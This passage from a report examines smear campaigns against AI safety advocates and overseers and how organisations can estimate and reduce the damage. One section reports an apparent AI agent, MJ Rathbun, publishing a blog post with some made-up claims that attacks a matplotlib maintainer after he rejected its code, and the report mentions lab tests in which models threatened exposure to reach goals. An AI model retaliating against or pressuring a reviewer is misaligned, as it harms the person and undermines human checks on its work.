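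Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. Obsolete considers the distinction between the two convenient, and quotes the *New York Times* reporter Teddy Schleifer as saying that personal donations let a company "have it both ways". This complaint about political influence is reasonable, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was involved in the articles on Sherman or PauseAI.

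PauseAI went well beyond the evidence when it wrote that AI companies seemed to be using their own models to smear safety advocates. Nobody has identified the model that wrote the articles, and Johnston said only that "perhaps" it was OpenAI's. Overstating such a charge is a mistake for any group that depends on being believed, because the company can then truthfully deny it.

Johnston has a stake in this too. He leads an organisation that campaigns against some of the conduct he investigates, and he says the same political network had already targeted him through an anonymous account whose AI-generated posts imitated grassroots opposition. Someone in that position might see connections too readily. But he described where to find the code and database so that readers could check them, and he called his account of how the site worked his "best guess". Press coverage added little independent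 confirmation. For example, Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* credits the findings to Johnston and describes no tests of its own. The super PAC's statement is better corroboration, because the super PAC had a strong reason to deny a connection.

### Fake extremists and attacks on legislators

After the Acutus story, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to belong to opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear a catastrophe from AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of those people and used violent language. According to Obsolete, two weeks before the attack on Altman, "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Transformer reports that in June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor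 was behind several anonymous accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed.

A false ally can damage critics of AI in a way that an open opponent cannot, by leading officials to associate worry about AI with threats of violence. An evaluator who reports a serious danger may then find officials less willing to meet her. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* accuses the super PAC of funding this kind of deception. The Tech Oversight Project is itself a campaign group, and may have taken the "John Doomer" account too seriously in its headline. "John Doomer" also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling, which looks more like parody. Articles in Acutus had blamed safety advocates' rhetoric for violence, but nobody has shown that the people who ran the account were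 involved in them.

The Tech Oversight Project also describes personal attacks on lawmakers who had pushed for stronger AI oversight, and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to ridicule the industry's critics. It does not identify the lawmakers or claim that the attacks changed how any of them voted. The group says people affiliated with Leading the Future did almost all the sharing, so few others may have seen the material. The role of AI in making it is unclear.

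Leading the Future's open spending probably worried legislators more than ridicule from an anonymous account did. Transformer reports that the super PAC spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and later endorsed the act. Spending on that scale may well deter other legislators from proposing similar laws, but it is ordinary electoral politics, unlike the anonymous ridicule.

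In both the Acutus case and the anonymous accounts case, the organisation at the top blamed a vendor. Contractors do act on their own, and both explanations may be true, but two such incidents within a few months would still suggest careless supervision. Lorenz had also uncovered a related campaign that offered influencers money, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, to present Chinese AI as a threat. The agency hired for that campaign told her it reported directly to Vlasto. The super PAC's leaders may therefore have worked more closely with some contractors than with others.

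### The MJ Rathbun incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and decide which proposed changes to accept. Willison (2026) describes how, in February 2026, an account that appeared to be an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled as good for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account, MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a post on its own blog that attacked him by name.

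The post was about 1,100 words long. 404 Media quotes it as saying that Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code "not because it was wrong" but because he had decided that AI agents were unwelcome, and as accusing him of "gatekeeping". Some of the post's factual claims were made up. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* warned that such claims "could have very real consequences".

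The operator came forward anonymously about six days later, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work through its own online accounts. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog frequently about its work and deal with comments by itself. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent passed on complaints about its post, the operator replied that it "should act more professional", and then left it running.

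A separate file described the agent's personality, calling it a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down", but also instructions not to be "an asshole" or leak private information. Nothing in it mentioned attacking anyone. Shambaugh found the file's mildness most remarkable, because people usually have to work hard to get a model to misbehave, and here a page of ordinary English seems to have been enough.

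The operator had an obvious reason to play down any personal involvement and could have made up the instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) reproduces one of Shambaugh's posts, and the database still describes the incident with the word "Allegedly". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. In laboratory tests with invented scenarios, AI models have also threatened to expose a person's secrets to achieve a goal.

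The attack did not frighten Shambaugh. In an interview published by the Casualty Actuarial Society as *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he had never thought an unhinged person was behind the rant. Caitlin Roper, the Australian activist whose abusers circulated her address, could not assume that no such person was behind the attacks on her. The agent later published an apology, and its account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

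Shambaugh argues that personalised defamation of this kind is now cheap, hard to trace and "effective". His own case is good evidence that it is cheap and hard to trace, but weaker evidence that it is effective. The incident went viral among programmers, and Willison, 404 Media and PC Gamer all sympathised with him. The clearest harm to him was the time he spent investigating the attack and explaining it in several long posts. Someone with fewer technical skills, or with an employer who saw the agent's post before any reply, could have fared worse.

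Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the dispute in an article that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh, and withdrew it when the error came to light. There is no sign of malice, but an overseer's credibility often depends on exactly what she has said. An invented quotation in a trusted publication could make an auditor seem to have exaggerated a finding or disclosed confidential information.

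Shambaugh resembled an overseer in that he judged an AI system's work, made an unwelcome decision under his own name, and then had his motives attacked. If the attack had embarrassed him into accepting the code, it would have weakened a check on software that many people use. Volunteers can also quit, so repeated attacks could leave a project with nobody willing to review its code.

Anyone could read the proposed code and judge Shambaugh's decision, and he could reply at once and publish all his evidence. Auditors bound by confidentiality have neither advantage, so the same post would probably do more harm to an auditor than it did to him. As far as anyone knows, no company stood to gain or lose money from the outcome of his case. A company with a product to protect would have a stronger motive to commission such a post.

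### The claim that Jacob Coxon's warning was staged

When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Obsolete reports that "conspiracy theories" about the message soon followed, and its response suggests they accused Coxon of astroturfing. It does not name the people who spread them, so it is unclear whether they were lying about Coxon or honestly suspicious of him.

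Obsolete replies that no astroturf campaign could win more than 100 million views on X in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. But a large audience proves only that people found the message interesting. It doesn't show whether a resignation was sincere or had professional help to spread. A sincere resignation can have such help, and Goertzel's essay alleged it without denying Coxon's sincerity.

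Colleagues' statements are more relevant to whether Coxon meant it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This seems an unlikely way to advertise how powerful Anthropic's models are, since few companies promote a product by announcing that they do not know how to make it safe. A sceptic could still treat the reply as part of the same performance.

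Coxon's background does not suggest that he is a practised publicist either. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) notes that almost nobody outside a small circle of safety advocates had heard of him before he resigned. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher". There is good reason to think that Coxon believes his prediction and that others at Anthropic share his concern, though none of this proves that the prediction is right.

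The accusation does not appear to have silenced him, since he testified to the New York City Council the following month. There is no evidence that AI helped spread it. A less prominent whistleblower could find the same accusation harder to rebut, because her critics can use any publicity as evidence against her. Few people will hear her warning without publicity, but if she gets help from a campaign group, her critics can call the whole thing a stunt.

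### AI companies as targets

AI companies also face covert smears. One of the two Chinese operations in OpenAI's report of June 2026 appears to have included a network of X accounts that attacked OpenAI itself. From late 2025 these accounts claimed, in varying words, that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls the claims "entirely false".

OpenAI connected the network to the operation because the network's accounts repeatedly interacted with accounts that posted text and cartoons from the banned ChatGPT users. Once, accounts from both groups also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. These accounts were new, had few or no followers, and looked fake. OpenAI judged that they were "likely" part of one operation but could not establish which institution its members worked for. None of the posts about stolen data seemed to contain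 text from OpenAI's models, so it is not known whether AI wrote them.

Very few people noticed the operation. OpenAI placed it in the lowest category of its impact scale, which covers activity that stays on one platform and does not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI found no sign that any genuine account with a large following had repeated the false claims. X appears to have suspended the accounts that OpenAI checked.

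OpenAI compares this with a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts denigrated Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant the company planned to build in Texas. In each case, OpenAI argues, the target was a private company in an industry that Beijing considered strategic. OpenAI also finds the timing significant, because the posts came during a dispute over tariffs and shortly after the Communist Party had made AI a priority in its next five-year plan. The comparison with Lynas is stronger evidence than the timing, because in a busy year posts can easily coincide with a relevant event by chance.

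OpenAI was both the victim and the investigator, and outsiders cannot easily check its assurance that nobody stole the data. A company in that position may be tempted to treat honest critics as part of a foreign campaign. To its credit, OpenAI describes the argument over data centres as legitimate and acknowledges that the fake accounts in that campaign linked to real news stories about electricity prices. A researcher who finds a real leak should still expect suspicion, and would be wise to publish evidence that others can test independently.

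### The cases compared

The table summarises the cases. "None reported" in the last column means that no effects have become public, though there may have been private ones.

| Target | Attacker and certainty of attribution | Role of AI | Reach | Effect on the target's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Sherman, broadcaster and AI safety campaigner | Acutus, certain. Novus probably ran it. Leading the Future said a vendor had apparently used it. No proof that OpenAI took part | Wrote nearly all the site's articles, at least in part, and probably handled interviews | Almost no readers, but the site said it had contacted every listed client | One client reportedly no longer worked with him, for unknown reasons |
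| Nathan Calvin of Encode, and PauseAI | Acutus, as above | Wrote the email to Calvin and probably sent it | Private emails, plus an article condemning PauseAI | None reported. Calvin's suspicion led to the site's exposure |
| Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project | Anonymous X account. Johnston blames the network around Leading the Future | Generated posts, according to Johnston | Unknown | None reported. He continued to investigate |
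| AI safety advocates and lawmakers | Anonymous X accounts. Build American AI admitted that a vendor was behind several | Unclear | Shared mostly by the super PAC's affiliates | None reported |
| Scott Shambaugh, volunteer code reviewer | The agent MJ Rathbun. The operator is anonymous, and its degree of independence is uncertain | Probably researched, wrote and published the attack | Widely discussed among programmers and in the technology press | Time spent investigating and replying. He was not afraid |
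| Jacob Coxon, former Anthropic researcher | Unnamed people who called his warning staged | None known | Unknown for the accusation. His own message had over 100 million views | None reported. He testified the next month |
| OpenAI | Network of fake X accounts, probably from China. Institution unknown | Unknown for the false claims. Linked accounts used ChatGPT | Little or no engagement | None reported |

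## Estimating the damage an attack would do

As far as anyone knows, most of these targets carried on with their work. In the UN Women survey, by contrast, 19% of the women had censored themselves at work. An organisation that employs overseers has to judge which outcome is more likely before it decides how much to spend on protection. That depends on who has to act on an overseer's findings, what those people already believe, whether the attack would reach them, and what the overseer would stop doing because of it.

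### Whose belief matters

A smear against an evaluator does less harm among people who can check the evaluator's finding. A developer's security team might repeat the test in an afternoon, while an official deciding whether to restrict the model has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. A useful estimate therefore starts with a list of the few people who must act on the finding, showing which of them could check it.

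An audience's existing beliefs may matter more than the quality of a forgery. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a fake recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army. Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared it in March 2024 and accused the general of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most commenters distrusted the post, mainly because it clashed with their political views. Some believed the recording but rejected Gould's account of it.

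Hardly anyone has firm opinions about an individual evaluator, so she can't count on loyal supporters to dismiss a fake. But officials may have opinions about AI safety groups in general, and an official who already sees evaluators as activists will be easier to convince that one of them cheated.

### Accusations against scientists

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how much personal accusations reduce support for a scientific claim. They gave 439 college students, and then 199 US adults, a series of claims by invented scientists. One was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a sentence attacking the research, the scientist or both. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and the researchers compared the ratings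 of attacked claims with the average for the same claim without an attack.

The table shows how much each attack lowered support for a claim. The figures are Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants read | Students | US adults |
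|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

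The last two effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The other four did not differ reliably from one another, so a consulting contract did about as much damage as a serious flaw in the study itself. This matters for AI evaluators because they rely on AI companies for access, which makes a conflict of interest easy to allege.

An anonymous smear would probably do less damage than these figures suggest. The accusations of fabrication came from an ethics committee of the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, and participants had no reason to doubt them. The charge of sloppiness was the opinion of unnamed colleagues, which may partly explain why its effect was weak. Participants also read no reply from the scientist. They had nothing at stake either, although similar ratings had matched people's choice between prescription drugs in earlier experiments by the same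 team.

An accusation that discredited both the data and the scientist did no more harm than one that discredited only the data. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a serious accusation may leave little trust for another to destroy. If they are right, many different smears may hurt a finding only slightly more than the first believable one, although answering them all would take the target far longer than answering just one.

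Experts may react differently from the public. Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which scientists cared much more about a researcher's methods than about the source of funding. A story about an evaluator's funding would probably do her less damage if she reports to a panel of specialists than if she reports to a minister.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

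A forgery may keep doing damage after it has been exposed. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 175 Americans learned about a fictional local official called John Carter. One group read a warning that the video they were about to see had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". They then watched what looked like secret footage of Carter in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. A comparison group got no warning and saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

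Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average was 0.87 in the warned group and −0.40 in the comparison group, a large difference (d = 0.96). Of the 75 warned participants, 52 accepted that the video was fake, and 54% of those still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The video had a similar effect on whether people thought him suitable for a public position (d = 1.02), a question closer to the one an overseer's employer would ask.

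The warning helped. In the second experiment, with 275 Americans, 86% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 47% of those who had read the specific warning. In the third, 223 people in the UK saw a fictional vegan influencer confess that she had eaten meat, and the warning lowered the corresponding share from 88% to 56%.

These effects are large, but the design may have inflated them. Participants judged an invented person in an invented story, with little to go on except the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot even though they knew it was fake within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. In real life, a viewer might also hear from the accused person's colleagues or read a newspaper's investigation.

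Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave participants more information and used much larger samples. They ran two experiments in the UK with 1,250 people each. Participants first read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician. Most then watched a deepfake in which another witness named the politician as the driver. Viewers who had read a warning thought the politician less likely to be guilty than viewers who had not, but more likely than people who had read only the briefing.

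In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect.

This somewhat surprised Spearing and colleagues, because in earlier research corrections had often repaired people's general impression of someone. They suggest that an accusation about a particular event is harder to undo. If the politician was not the driver, people still want to know who was, and the false accusation is the only answer they have. An auditor would face a similar problem if a confidential draft had really leaked and a fake recording named her as the source. A smear that seems to explain a real event is therefore likely to last longer than a general insult.

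The first experiment also suggests that familiarity helps people notice a fake. British participants found the accusation slightly more convincing when the AI-made witness spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because they found it harder to hear what was wrong with the voice. An official who has never met an overseer or heard her speak may similarly find it harder to notice a fake of her.

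### Genuine evidence that people dismiss as fake

If an overseer exposes wrongdoing, the people responsible may also attack her evidence by falsely calling it fake. The benefit they gain from this is known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

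When a scandal was reported in text, politicians who falsely called it fake news gained more support than those who apologized or stayed silent, and at least as much as those who simply denied it. Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the claim worked on voters from different parties. It mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video. The claim did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have wanted an excuse to stay loyal more than they doubted the story. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the politicians' gains.

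A whistleblower's evidence often consists of emails, chat logs and internal documents, which are more like the text reports in the experiments than the videos. An AI company's investors and customers may be as glad as voters to have a reason to ignore bad news, but the experiments did not test this.

Video can also become less persuasive if someone other than the accused seems to be claiming that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky falsely warned 38 people that a video was a deepfake, then showed them the video, an unedited recording of an actor playing Carter. Of these people, 66% judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90% of those who saw it without a warning. Participants probably thought the warning came from a social media platform, which may have made it more credible than a politician's own denial.

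### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Other research gives reason to doubt that AI can easily change what people think in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and studied 3,160 registered voters from three US states who used it. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other users kept the normal chatbot. Eight weeks later, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view on the same subject.

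The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The covert arguments shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, an estimate so uncertain that the true effect could be zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

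The covert arguments had so little effect partly because people seldom saw them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the users it was meant to persuade, and 40% of those users never saw a mention. The researchers had already added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

Even among people whom the arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on the subject in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one, and a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also seemed to notice something was wrong. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

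### Policies and strangers

These results should lower estimates of what a smear would do to public opinion. The experiments with invented scientists and officials measured the effect on people who had to read or watch the accusation, but most of the public would never see an attack on an AI evaluator. Velez and colleagues argue that persuasion research should measure how often a message reaches people as well as how well it works on those it reaches.

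An attack on an overseer can overcome the problem of reach, because the attacker can send a fake recording directly to the official who will read her report. The official might also look her up or ask a chatbot whether she is reliable. Either way, the official would be paying attention to the subject, and that kind of attention made the open conversation about basic income so much more effective than the covert remarks.

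A belief about a stranger may also be easier to change than an opinion on a policy. Most voters have some views on work and welfare to weigh against a new argument, but a single accusation may be nearly all an official knows about an evaluator. This difference could be smaller than it seems. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected few Americans to have firm opinions on it, and the covert arguments still had little effect.

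An accusation can do harm even when people mostly disbelieve it. A slight doubt about an auditor may be enough to make a client choose another, whereas a voter who becomes slightly more sympathetic to basic income will usually vote the same way as before.

None of these experiments tested how a smear of a real AI evaluator affects the officials who rely on her. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect a small effect on the general public and to plan for a much larger one on a decision-maker who receives the accusation directly and knows little else about her.

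### How far an attack would travel

OpenAI rates covert campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale sorts campaigns by where their material has spread (Brookings, *The Breakout Scale*). Outsiders can see this immediately, but they rarely know what a campaign was meant to achieve or whether it changed anyone's behaviour. The examples in the table are invented.

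| Category | How far the material has spread | Example of an attack on an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake accounts on X tell each other that she takes bribes |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Opponents of AI regulation repeat the claim on X and Reddit |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Programmers and investors discuss it on X, Reddit and YouTube |
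| Four | Mainstream media | A newspaper reports the claim |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | A senator repeats it in a speech |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | A ministry suspends her contract |

The scale works well for attacks that depend on a large audience. It also discourages people from relying on follower counts. In one pro-Russian operation that OpenAI investigated, several Facebook pages had almost no followers. But the operators placed articles by an invented author, "Manuel Godsin", on African news sites, and OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four. An overseer's employer should take an obscure smear more seriously once a journalist starts asking about it.

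The scale underrates or misses an attack aimed at one employer or client. Acutus, the AI-written news site, would rank near the bottom, even though it said it had contacted every listed client of John Sherman's firm. A private email to a university would not appear on the scale. The attack might reach Category Six if the university dismissed the overseer, because that could count as concrete action, but by then she would have lost her job.

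EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several ways of measuring disinformation and finds that the Breakout Scale gives more weight to reach than to harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a similar criticism and proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations with AI, how far fake personas have become part of a community, and information in AI models, which a chatbot might repeat.

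A simpler method for a small organisation is to go back to its list of people who must act on a finding and check which of them an attacker could contact directly. It should assume that the accusation will reach those people, however few others see it.

### What the overseer would stop doing

Some attacks do damage by making the target pull back from her work, so the estimate should also cover the work she might stop doing. She and her manager can go through the coming year's tasks, such as signing reports, testifying and meeting officials, and ask which she would give up during a month of abuse. They should also ask whether a colleague could take over. If she is the only person who understands a test and she no longer wants her name on the results, the organisation may lose the finding.

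Even a target who is not intimidated loses time, as Scott Shambaugh did when an AI agent attacked him. But heavy pressure does not always silence people. In the status reports OpenAI examined, the Chinese user described a campaign in which more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments about one pro-Taiwan account on X. The user said the campaign also sent the account's owner terrorist images and filed false complaints. The account was still active at the end of November 2025.

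An overseer may not know how she would react to an attack, and may not want to admit to her manager that she would be afraid. It is safer to write down a range, from a few days spent on replies to several months away from public work, than to rely on one confident guess.

### A worked example

Multiplying these estimates together gives the expected loss. In an example with invented figures, an organisation has three evaluators who speak in public. Each has a 15% chance per year of facing a serious campaign, which would take up 100 working days, including the time of colleagues who help. The expected loss is 3 × 0.15 × 100 = 45 working days a year.

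The organisation is considering a protective measure that would take 15 days of staff time a year and halve the loss. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of a campaign.

| Yearly chance per person | Expected loss | Days the measure saves | Days left after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 15% | 45 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

On this count, the measure is worth its cost if the chance of a serious campaign is 15%, but not if it is 5%. Nobody has reliable figures for how often AI overseers face such campaigns, but the organisation only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 10%.

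A measure that stays useful for longer takes less time per year. If the 15 days went into a plan that stayed useful for three years, the work would average 5 days a year, and the plan would be worthwhile at any chance above about 3.3%.

The expected loss doesn't show how bad a single year could be. If the three evaluators' risks were independent, there would be a 61% chance (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) that none of them faced a campaign in a given year. But an attacker who dislikes the organisation may go after everyone in it, and in the extreme case a campaign hits all three evaluators or none. The expected loss is still 45 days, but it now comes from a 15% chance of losing 300 days at once. If each evaluator works 220 days a year, that is almost half of the team's time, and a small organisation might reasonably spend more than 22.5 days to halve such a loss.

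The sum leaves out distress, findings that an evaluator quietly drops, and colleagues who resign. It also leaves out some benefits of protective measures. For example, better records can prevent ordinary mistakes even if no attack happens.

The sum's most serious omission is timing. In another invented case, a regulator will decide on Friday whether a company may release a model. On Wednesday, the official in charge receives a fake recording in which the auditor asks the company for money. The official sets the auditor's report aside, and the regulator approves the release. Experts show that the recording is fake by the following Wednesday. The auditor has lost only five working days, which would add little to the sum, but her report can no longer affect the decision.

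The official did not have to believe the recording. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes a related point about the International Criminal Court, where a commander could benefit procedurally from claiming that a genuine video of an unlawful order is fake, even if the claim never persuades the judges. Likewise, a regulator may miss the chance to use an accurate report because investigating an accusation takes time.

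The organisation should consider its most important deadlines separately. For each decision that depends on its work, it can estimate how long disproving a false accusation would take and whether the decision could wait that long. If a decision can wait a month, the main damage will probably be lost time. If it can't, protection may be worth buying even when the yearly chance of an attack is only 5%.

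## Preparing people before an attack

An organisation that spends staff time on protection should start by getting home addresses removed from the internet, because this can take months. Disclosing interests, checking unknown contacts, signing official statements and agreeing on a support plan are quicker, though each can fail in a different way.

### Home addresses and accounts

Companies called data brokers collect personal information, usually without people's knowledge, and sell it. The suspect in a deadly 2025 attack on Minnesota politicians allegedly used about a dozen of them to research his intended victims (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, *Let My Data Go*, 2026).

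In late 2025 the same researchers sent requests to brokers registered in California in the names of two invented people. The 322 requests to delete data took about 25 hours, and the 358 to stop selling it took about 20. State law requires brokers to report what happened to a deletion request, but in 70% of cases they never did, though some may have regarded an on-screen confirmation as enough. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people. Because these people did not exist, the study could not show how often brokers delete real data, and some brokers may have ignored requests that looked fake. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that brokers that met California's reporting rules granted a high share of requests, but those are probably the more conscientious companies.

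If each of the three evaluators in the earlier worked example spent 25 hours on deletion requests, those requests alone would take more than nine working days in total, well over half of the 15 days the organisation was considering.

CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) describes a much faster option for Californians, a free state platform that sends one deletion request to more than 650 registered brokers. Over 550,000 people had signed up by early October. For 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted their data, and for 70%, 100 or more brokers had. These figures don't show that a person's address can no longer be found, since brokers may keep information from public records and a stalker needs only one listing. Results can take up to 90 days, so a request filed on the day an auditor's report appears may not protect her in time. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a broker that later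 obtains the data again must delete it again.

People elsewhere can pay for a removal service, which costs from $19.99 to more than $1,000 a year according to Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 people who used one of four services for a month. On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they had found about each person, from 23.4% for Kanary to 76.6% for Incogni. The 25 participants who checked the records recognised only 41.1% as their own, so some of the deleted records probably belonged to strangers with similar names. Most participants were students, and a mid-career auditor who owns a house will have more records to remove.

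Removal by hand may work better than a removal service. In the Consumer Reports test cited by He and colleagues, manual requests removed 70% of profiles, while services removed 35%. But The Record reports that data often reappeared weeks or months after volunteers had removed it. An employer outside California could reasonably buy a subscription to a service and also have someone search for each overseer's name every few months. That person can then send manual removal requests to the people-search sites that appear, which are the brokers a stranger is most likely to use.

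Overseers can prepare for an attack by securing their accounts. If an overseer uses separate email addresses and phone numbers for work and private life, a leaked list of work contacts will not lead strangers to her family. A password manager and a passkey or physical security key make it harder for an attacker to take over an account and publish in her name. She should secure her main email account first, since anyone who controls it can reset the passwords of her other accounts. People most often overlook old accounts, such as a forum profile under a recognizable username, and pictures of the house posted by relatives.

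### Address-protection laws

Several US states give certain officials a legal right to keep their addresses private. In 2020, a disgruntled lawyer looked up the home address of Esther Salas, a federal judge, went there and killed her son. New Jersey then passed Daniel's Law, which lets police, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families ask businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers (Bloomberg Law, *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026).

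The law has at least led to demands that businesses cannot easily ignore. Nearly 20,000 officers assigned their claims to a company, Atlas Data Privacy, which could then send notices and sue on a large scale. FIRE's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* explains the free-speech problem with the law, which restricts publishing an address even when that address remains in public records.

That difficulty may lead courts to strike down such laws. In August 2026 New Jersey's highest court held that officials can claim actual damages without proving anything about the publisher's state of mind, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). A federal appeals court must now decide whether such a law is constitutional, and experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* expect the court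 to strike it down. In October a different federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version, which let officials sue without first warning the business, according to Smalley's *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (2026). More than a dozen other states have similar laws, and those that require a warning may be more likely to survive.

Movement Advancement Project's *Laws Protecting Election Officials Against Threats* counted 19 states, plus the District of Columbia, that also had laws protecting election workers in June 2026. The most relevant laws here are those like Vermont's, which sets up a confidentiality programme to remove election workers' information from public records, according to Public Citizen's *State Legislation to Protect Election Officials*. Nobody seems to have measured whether laws for judges or election workers have reduced attacks on them.

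Daniel's Law does not cover AI regulators or private evaluators, but California's Safe at Home programme, which provides a substitute mailing address, could cover some of them. The California Secretary of State's *What is the Safe at Home program?* lists public employees and contractors who fear for their safety among those eligible. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires that they face threats, violence or harassment from the public because of their work for a public body. An inspector at a state agency or an evaluator under contract to it could therefore apply. An evaluator working for an AI company could not apply on this ground, but could if she were a victim of stalking.

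Safe at Home has limits even for people enrolled in it. State and local agencies must accept the substitute address, but the California Secretary of State warns that private businesses and the federal government need not. Getting a substitute address also doesn't remove the old one from a data broker's files.

Federal law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. In 2025 Senator Ron Wyden tried to pass a bill protecting all Americans' data from brokers, and then a narrower one for state and local officials, judges and survivors of abuse. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Blocks Bill to Extend Privacy Protections Nationwide* reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected to both and offered to take the issue up in committee. A private evaluator in the United States should plan as though no law will keep her address private.

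### Disclosing interests

An attacker cannot honestly present an auditor's consulting fee as a secret if she listed it on her own website two years earlier. Her public list should cover funders, past employers, shares, paid advice and close relatives who work in the industry, as well as benefits that are easy to forget, such as free computing credits from a company whose models she tests. A whistleblower who had help from a campaign group or a publicist should say so when she goes public, since critics will look for it.

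The evidence for early disclosure is indirect. Participants in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues learned of a scientist's financial interest from an accusation, and nobody tested whether hearing it first from the scientist would have reduced the damage. An evaluator who discloses a financial interest may therefore lose some trust that she would have kept if nobody had looked into it. She should still disclose it, because an attacker will probably look for it and because officials who rely on her work are entitled to know.

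Even sympathetic readers ask about funding. After Johnston exposed the anonymous site Acutus, one reader praised the investigation but complained that Johnston's own publication named no author on its "about" page, and asked where the funding came from.

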